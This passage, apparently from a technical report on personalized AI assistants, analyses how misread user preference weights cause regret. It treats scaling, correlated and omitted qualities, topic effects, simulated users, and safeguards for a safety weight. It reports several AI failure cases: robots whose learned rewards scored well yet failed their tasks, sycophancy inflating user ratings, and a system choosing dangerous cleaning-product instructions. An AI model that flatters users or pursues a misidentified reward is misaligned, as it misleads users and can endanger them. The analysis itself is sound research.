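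In such a search, the merge coefficients would be settings to try, so they wouldn't have to match the user's trade-off weights. Searching over coefficients for the 29 specialists that Shen and colleagues merge for medical summaries would be much harder. If no setting makes an answer like Dana's balanced toast likely, the search also couldn't make a model write one reliably, and the system would need to choose among finished answers instead.

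## How errors in the weights become errors in the answers

Most systems that infer weights have only a few noisy choices to work with, so their estimates will be somewhat wrong. The harm to the user depends on how much the error changes the answer.

### The cost of a misread weight

Suppose a user's true weights are w and the system estimates v. Let f(w) and f(v) be the scores of the best answer under each vector. The user's regret is

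regret = w·(f(w) − f(v)).

The system chose f(v) because no answer has a higher weighted sum under v. This means that v·(f(w) − f(v)) is zero or negative, so subtracting it from the regret can't make the total smaller:

regret ≤ (w − v)·(f(w) − f(v)).

The first factor on the right is the error in the weights, and the second is the resulting change in the scores. The loss is small if either factor is small. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is v·(f(v) − f(w)), which *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) calls the suboptimality loss. It measures how much worse the user's ideal answer is than the system's answer under the estimated weights. A system that sees which answer the user would have picked can calculate this loss without knowing w.

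On a smooth front, a small error in the weights moves the answer by a roughly proportional amount, so the loss grows with the square of the error. For example, if the front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and every weight vector is scaled to length 1, the best point has the same coordinates as the weight vector. An error of δ degrees then reduces the user's utility from 1 to cos δ. The table shows the loss for someone who values both qualities equally.

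| Error | Estimated weights, scaled to sum to one | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.4% |
| 10° | (0.41, 0.59) | 1.5% |
| 20° | (0.32, 0.68) | 6% |
| 30° | (0.21, 0.79) | 13% |
| 45° | (0, 1) | 29% |

On this front the loss is exactly 1 minus the cosine similarity, but that isn't true of fronts in general. The same error causes a larger loss where the model moves faster along the front, a rate Jiang and colleagues call traversal speed. For the model trained on Dana's three answers, mistaking a weight of 0.6 for 0.5 loses 13% of the weighted sum, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.8 loses less than 1%.

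If there are only two answers, with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best one switches abruptly at equal weights. A user with weights (0.55, 0.45) loses nothing if the system estimates them as (0.51, 0.49). If it estimates them as (0.45, 0.55), the user gets the second answer, worth 0.45 instead of 0.55, and loses 18% of the value. The further the true weights are from the switching point, the larger the error has to be to change the answer, but the more the user loses if it does.

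Research on inverse linear optimization, which infers a person's weights from their best choices, gives bounds on the total loss over many decisions, called regret. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier result that total regret is at most proportional to 1/Δ² if the true weights always stay at least Δ from a switching point. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) removes that condition and shows that the best achievable total regret in d dimensions is proportional to √d, regardless of the number of decisions. But the algorithm that achieves this needs an impractical amount of computation, and the system has to see the person's best choice after every decision.

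The inequality depends on two assumptions. The first is that the user's utility is a weighted sum. Someone like Dana has no true weights, so the formula can't measure her loss. The second is that the model gives the best answer for the weights it receives. If its answer falls short of the best weighted sum under v, the shortfall is added to the limit on regret. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) finds that models are brittle for weights that their training data covered poorly, so users with unusual tastes may get poor answers even when their weights are accurate.

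### Dimensions on different scales

The system can misread a weight if the noise level is fixed at the wrong value, the wording is ambiguous, or the user's wishes change. The same error can occur if the scale of the scores changes after the system has inferred the weights.

Suppose Quentin values a point of accuracy as much as a point of brevity. Among the answers used to fit his weights, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points and brevity 1 point, so his weights after standardization are (0.67, 0.33). The developer then releases a model that is almost always accurate, and the standard deviation of accuracy falls to 0.5. If the system standardizes the new scores but keeps the old weights, a point of accuracy counts for 0.67/0.5 = 1.33 and a point of brevity still counts for 0.33. The assistant now gives up as many as four points of brevity for one of accuracy, although Quentin's tastes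 haven't changed. Saving the original means and standard deviations with the weights, and using them to standardize new scores, would prevent this.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three unstandardized rewards in which the reward with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the variance of their sum. Rescaling each reward by its lowest and highest values requires knowing those values in advance. Lee and colleagues avoid this by scoring each answer relative to the others in its training batch, and their model reached nearly the same front with either method.

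Standardization can also erase the weights if it is done after they are applied. *RVPO* (2026) trains models on checklists where an essential criterion might have a weight of 1 and an optional one 0.3. Multiplying a criterion's scores by 0.3 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.3, so standardizing them afterwards cancels the weight, and the optional criterion counts as much as the essential one. Applying the weights after standardizing preserves them, although this change gave mixed results in single training runs on medical questions.

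### Dimensions that rise and fall together

Suppose Rosa cares only about accuracy, but in every pair she sees, the more accurate answer is also longer by the same number of points. Any weights on accuracy and length that sum to one then give the same predictions. Asking more questions like these adds no information about her weights, so a system that started from equal weights would keep them. Later, it has to choose between a short answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and a long one that scores 0.5 and 0.8. At equal weights, the long answer scores 0.65 and the short one 0.60, so the system picks the long answer. Rosa gets an accuracy of 0.5 instead of 0.9, a 44% loss of utility.

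Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured this effect with answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. A simulated user gave these qualities weights of 0.25 and 0.75. They trained reward models on the user's choices but not the scores, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. They tested the models on new answers in which the correlation was either the same as in training or negative.

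| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the most realistic. Accuracy in that row falls by 8.1 points when the correlation reverses. But it falls by 4.8 points even for the model trained on uncorrelated qualities, so the correlation in training explains only part of the drop. The first column hardly changes, so a test on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

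The same problem can make a robot fail even when its learned reward predicts choices accurately. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for simulated robots on about 52,000 comparisons. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6% of new choices correctly. But nearly all the example runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The robot succeeded in 60% of its runs, compared with 99% when trained on the true reward. A robot that scratches an itch succeeded in only 1% of its runs, although its learned reward was 92.8% accurate.

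These rewards were neural networks with many inputs, which can go wrong in more ways than a short weight vector, but the remedy is similar for both. The system should ask about pairs of answers that separate the qualities, such as a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Such pairs may be rare, so the system may have to write them.

### A missing quality

If a quality that matters to the user isn't on the list, its influence can end up in the weight of another quality. Suppose Samir's weights are 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.2 for brevity and 0.5 for friendliness, but the system doesn't measure friendliness. In the questions, friendly answers tend to be longer, so each extra point of brevity comes with an average of 0.6 points less friendliness. In an ordinary linear fit, the estimated weight on brevity is

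true weight + missing weight × slope = 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.1.

The system concludes that Samir dislikes short answers, although he slightly prefers them. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. More choices of the same kind don't remove it, as *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows for neural networks. The bias can be large. In an example from *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), which concerns how people judge probabilities, the true weights are 0.2 and 0.7, but leaving one term out of the analysis gives an estimate of about −0.51 for the other weight.

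Answer length has this effect on real people's choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants in the PRISM dataset back after two years to compare four models blind. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was fine-tuned on all the PRISM participants' earlier choices together, the third also learned a set of numbers for each person, and the fourth was given a description of the person in its prompt. Participants picked the fourth model's first reply least often, in 17.7% of trials, against 25% by chance.

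The prompted model also wrote the shortest first replies, and the odds that a participant would pick a reply rose 57% with every extra 100 characters. When the researchers controlled for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. If they had ignored length, they would have concluded that people dislike this kind of personalization.

Flattery had a similar influence. With length held constant, each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. A system that doesn't measure flattery may infer that a user puts a high weight on helpfulness when the user actually likes being flattered. Measuring flattery separately would reduce this risk but add another weight to estimate.

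### Choices that reflect the topic

Tova mostly asks her assistant about medicines, and she nearly always picks the more cautious answer. The system infers a high weight on harmlessness, so when she asks for party game ideas, it suggests something safe and dull. Her choices accurately showed how she wants medical questions answered, but not her tastes in general.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested an extreme case of this. In their simulation, some users judged answers only by helpfulness and wrote ordinary requests, while others judged only by harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. All three reward model designs received each user's goal as input, and they predicted choices well on each group's usual prompts. But when users with one goal judged answers to the other group's prompts, accuracy was just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when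 the training data included more of these mismatched cases. Training one of the models not to use information about the type of prompt also helped, except when goal and prompt type were perfectly linked.

Assigning prompts at random would separate the person's influence from the topic's, but users would then have to judge answers to questions they never asked. *EXACT* (2026) instead uses a person's earlier choices on similar prompts, which leaves less evidence for each topic. If Tova has made 20 choices spread evenly over five topics, at most four of them are relevant to her party game.

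### Simulated users and real people

Many methods that infer weights were tested mainly on simulated users, who may be easier to learn from than real people. Suppose a simulated user gives the reply that matches their weights 90% of the time, and a real person does so 70% of the time. If both possible replies were equally likely beforehand, each reply provides 0.53 bits from the simulated user and 0.12 bits from the real person. A set-up phase that needs 10 questions in simulation would then need about 45 with the real person.

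The most direct comparison so far is PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials, so their own inconsistency explains only part of GPT-4o's errors.

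The simulated users were also biased by position. In the version with separate conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, while people did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Averaged over everyone, however, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did. Simulation can therefore help find which method people like best on average, even though it is a poor guide to one person's weights.

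Giving simulated users detailed profiles may not solve the problem. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with no features had very similar preferences to personas built from people's demographics and personalities. A method tested on such users could do well by learning the language model's own preferences.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared systems that learn from a user's edits to summaries. With simulated users, two learning methods needed fewer changes than an unpersonalized system after a single edit. With people, only one of the methods improved over ten summaries, and that result is doubtful because its users seemed tired and mostly deleted sentences. In the task of editing for children, people's versions averaged 88 tokens and GPT-4o's averaged 157. The human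 results come from only 30 people, after the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished the study.

Real people also give different evidence depending on what the system records. In PRISM-X, the model that a participant spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched the one they said they preferred only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance among four models. Weights inferred from attention could therefore differ greatly from weights inferred from stated choices.

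### A safety weight read as near zero

Each of these errors can push a weight on safety towards zero. Suppose Uma's weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. All her set-up questions were about recipes and spreadsheets, where every answer was equally safe, so her choices contained no information about her safety weight. A system that fits only her choices might put all the weight on helpfulness.

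She later asks which cleaning products she can mix. Answer P gives full instructions without warnings and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Answer Q leaves out the dangerous combinations and scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Under her true weights, Q scores 0.76 overall and P scores 0.66, but the system picks P.

Uma's regret is 13% of the best utility, about the same as for a 30-degree error on the quarter circle. If only one prompt in a hundred involves safety, her average loss is about 0.13%, too small to detect in most win-rate tests. Measured as regret, a dangerous answer is also only a small loss of satisfaction, even though it could injure her or someone else. Developers therefore have reason to protect the safety weight more than the others and to test it on prompts where safety matters.

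Even an accurate estimate of a user's weights can lead to a dangerous answer, as it did in AMPLe's test with a user who put little weight on harmlessness.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is a *minimum weight*. Q beats P whenever the weight on safety is above 0.2, so a minimum of 0.25 would protect Uma. But it can give worse answers to people whose true weight is lower. A poison specialist with a safety weight of 0.1 would prefer P, and would lose 12% by getting Q. A minimum weight also makes danger count against an answer without limiting how dangerous the answer can be. At a safety weight of 0.25, the system would still pick a dangerous answer that scores (1, 0) over a refusal that scores (0.2, 1), by 0.75 to 0.40.

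MATO, from Luo and colleagues, adjusts the weights as it generates text, but these adjustments can't replace a minimum weight. The method multiplies each starting weight by a correction, so a weight of zero stays at zero. A correction that raises the odds of a wish sevenfold would lift a weight of 0.01 only to about 0.07.

With a *fixed constraint*, the system might consider only answers with a safety score of at least 0.5, then pick the one with the highest weighted sum. This excludes P whatever the weights are, even for the poison specialist. The constraint also depends on accurate safety scores. The reward model might score an ordinary chemistry lesson at 0.4, which would deny it to every user, or a dangerous answer at 0.6, which would let it through.

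*Falling back on the average* means mixing the estimate with a typical user's weights, and relying more on the typical weights when there is less evidence. Suppose the typical safety weight is 0.3 and the system estimates Uma's as zero. An equal mix gives 0.15, which still selects P. The system switches to Q only if the typical weight makes up more than two thirds of the mix. Bayesian Pairwise Merging falls back on equal weights when it has no choices to learn from, so the weight it gives safety depends on how many dimensions are listed. If safety is one of 29 dimensions, it gets about 3% of the total weight.

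PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, suggests that most users lose little when a system falls back on other people's choices. Participants picked the first reply of the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials and that of the model tuned on everyone's choices in 28.5%. After whole conversations, their ratings of the two models differed by only about 1.5 points out of 100. But the average serves people with unusual tastes badly, and they have the most to gain from personalization. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built around individual users' stated needs, reward models given no information about the user pick the right answer 70% to 75% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining gap, more than 20 points, to personal preferences.

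Finally, the system can *show the estimate to the user*. Uma might not notice a problem with a weight of 0.02, but she would probably object to the sentence "You don't mind answers that leave out safety warnings". People seem to want this kind of involvement. Participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods based on their own judgments and stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. A correction may also stay valid for a long time. Two years after writing a description of their ideal assistant, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half chose to edit it.

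Checking an estimate takes time, and a user can approve one that is wrong. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that people who help build a model of their preferences may trust it too much, and questions whether people have settled views for a system to discover. If Uma has never thought about safety warnings, she may accept whatever description the system shows her, and her approval would make a wrong weight look confirmed.
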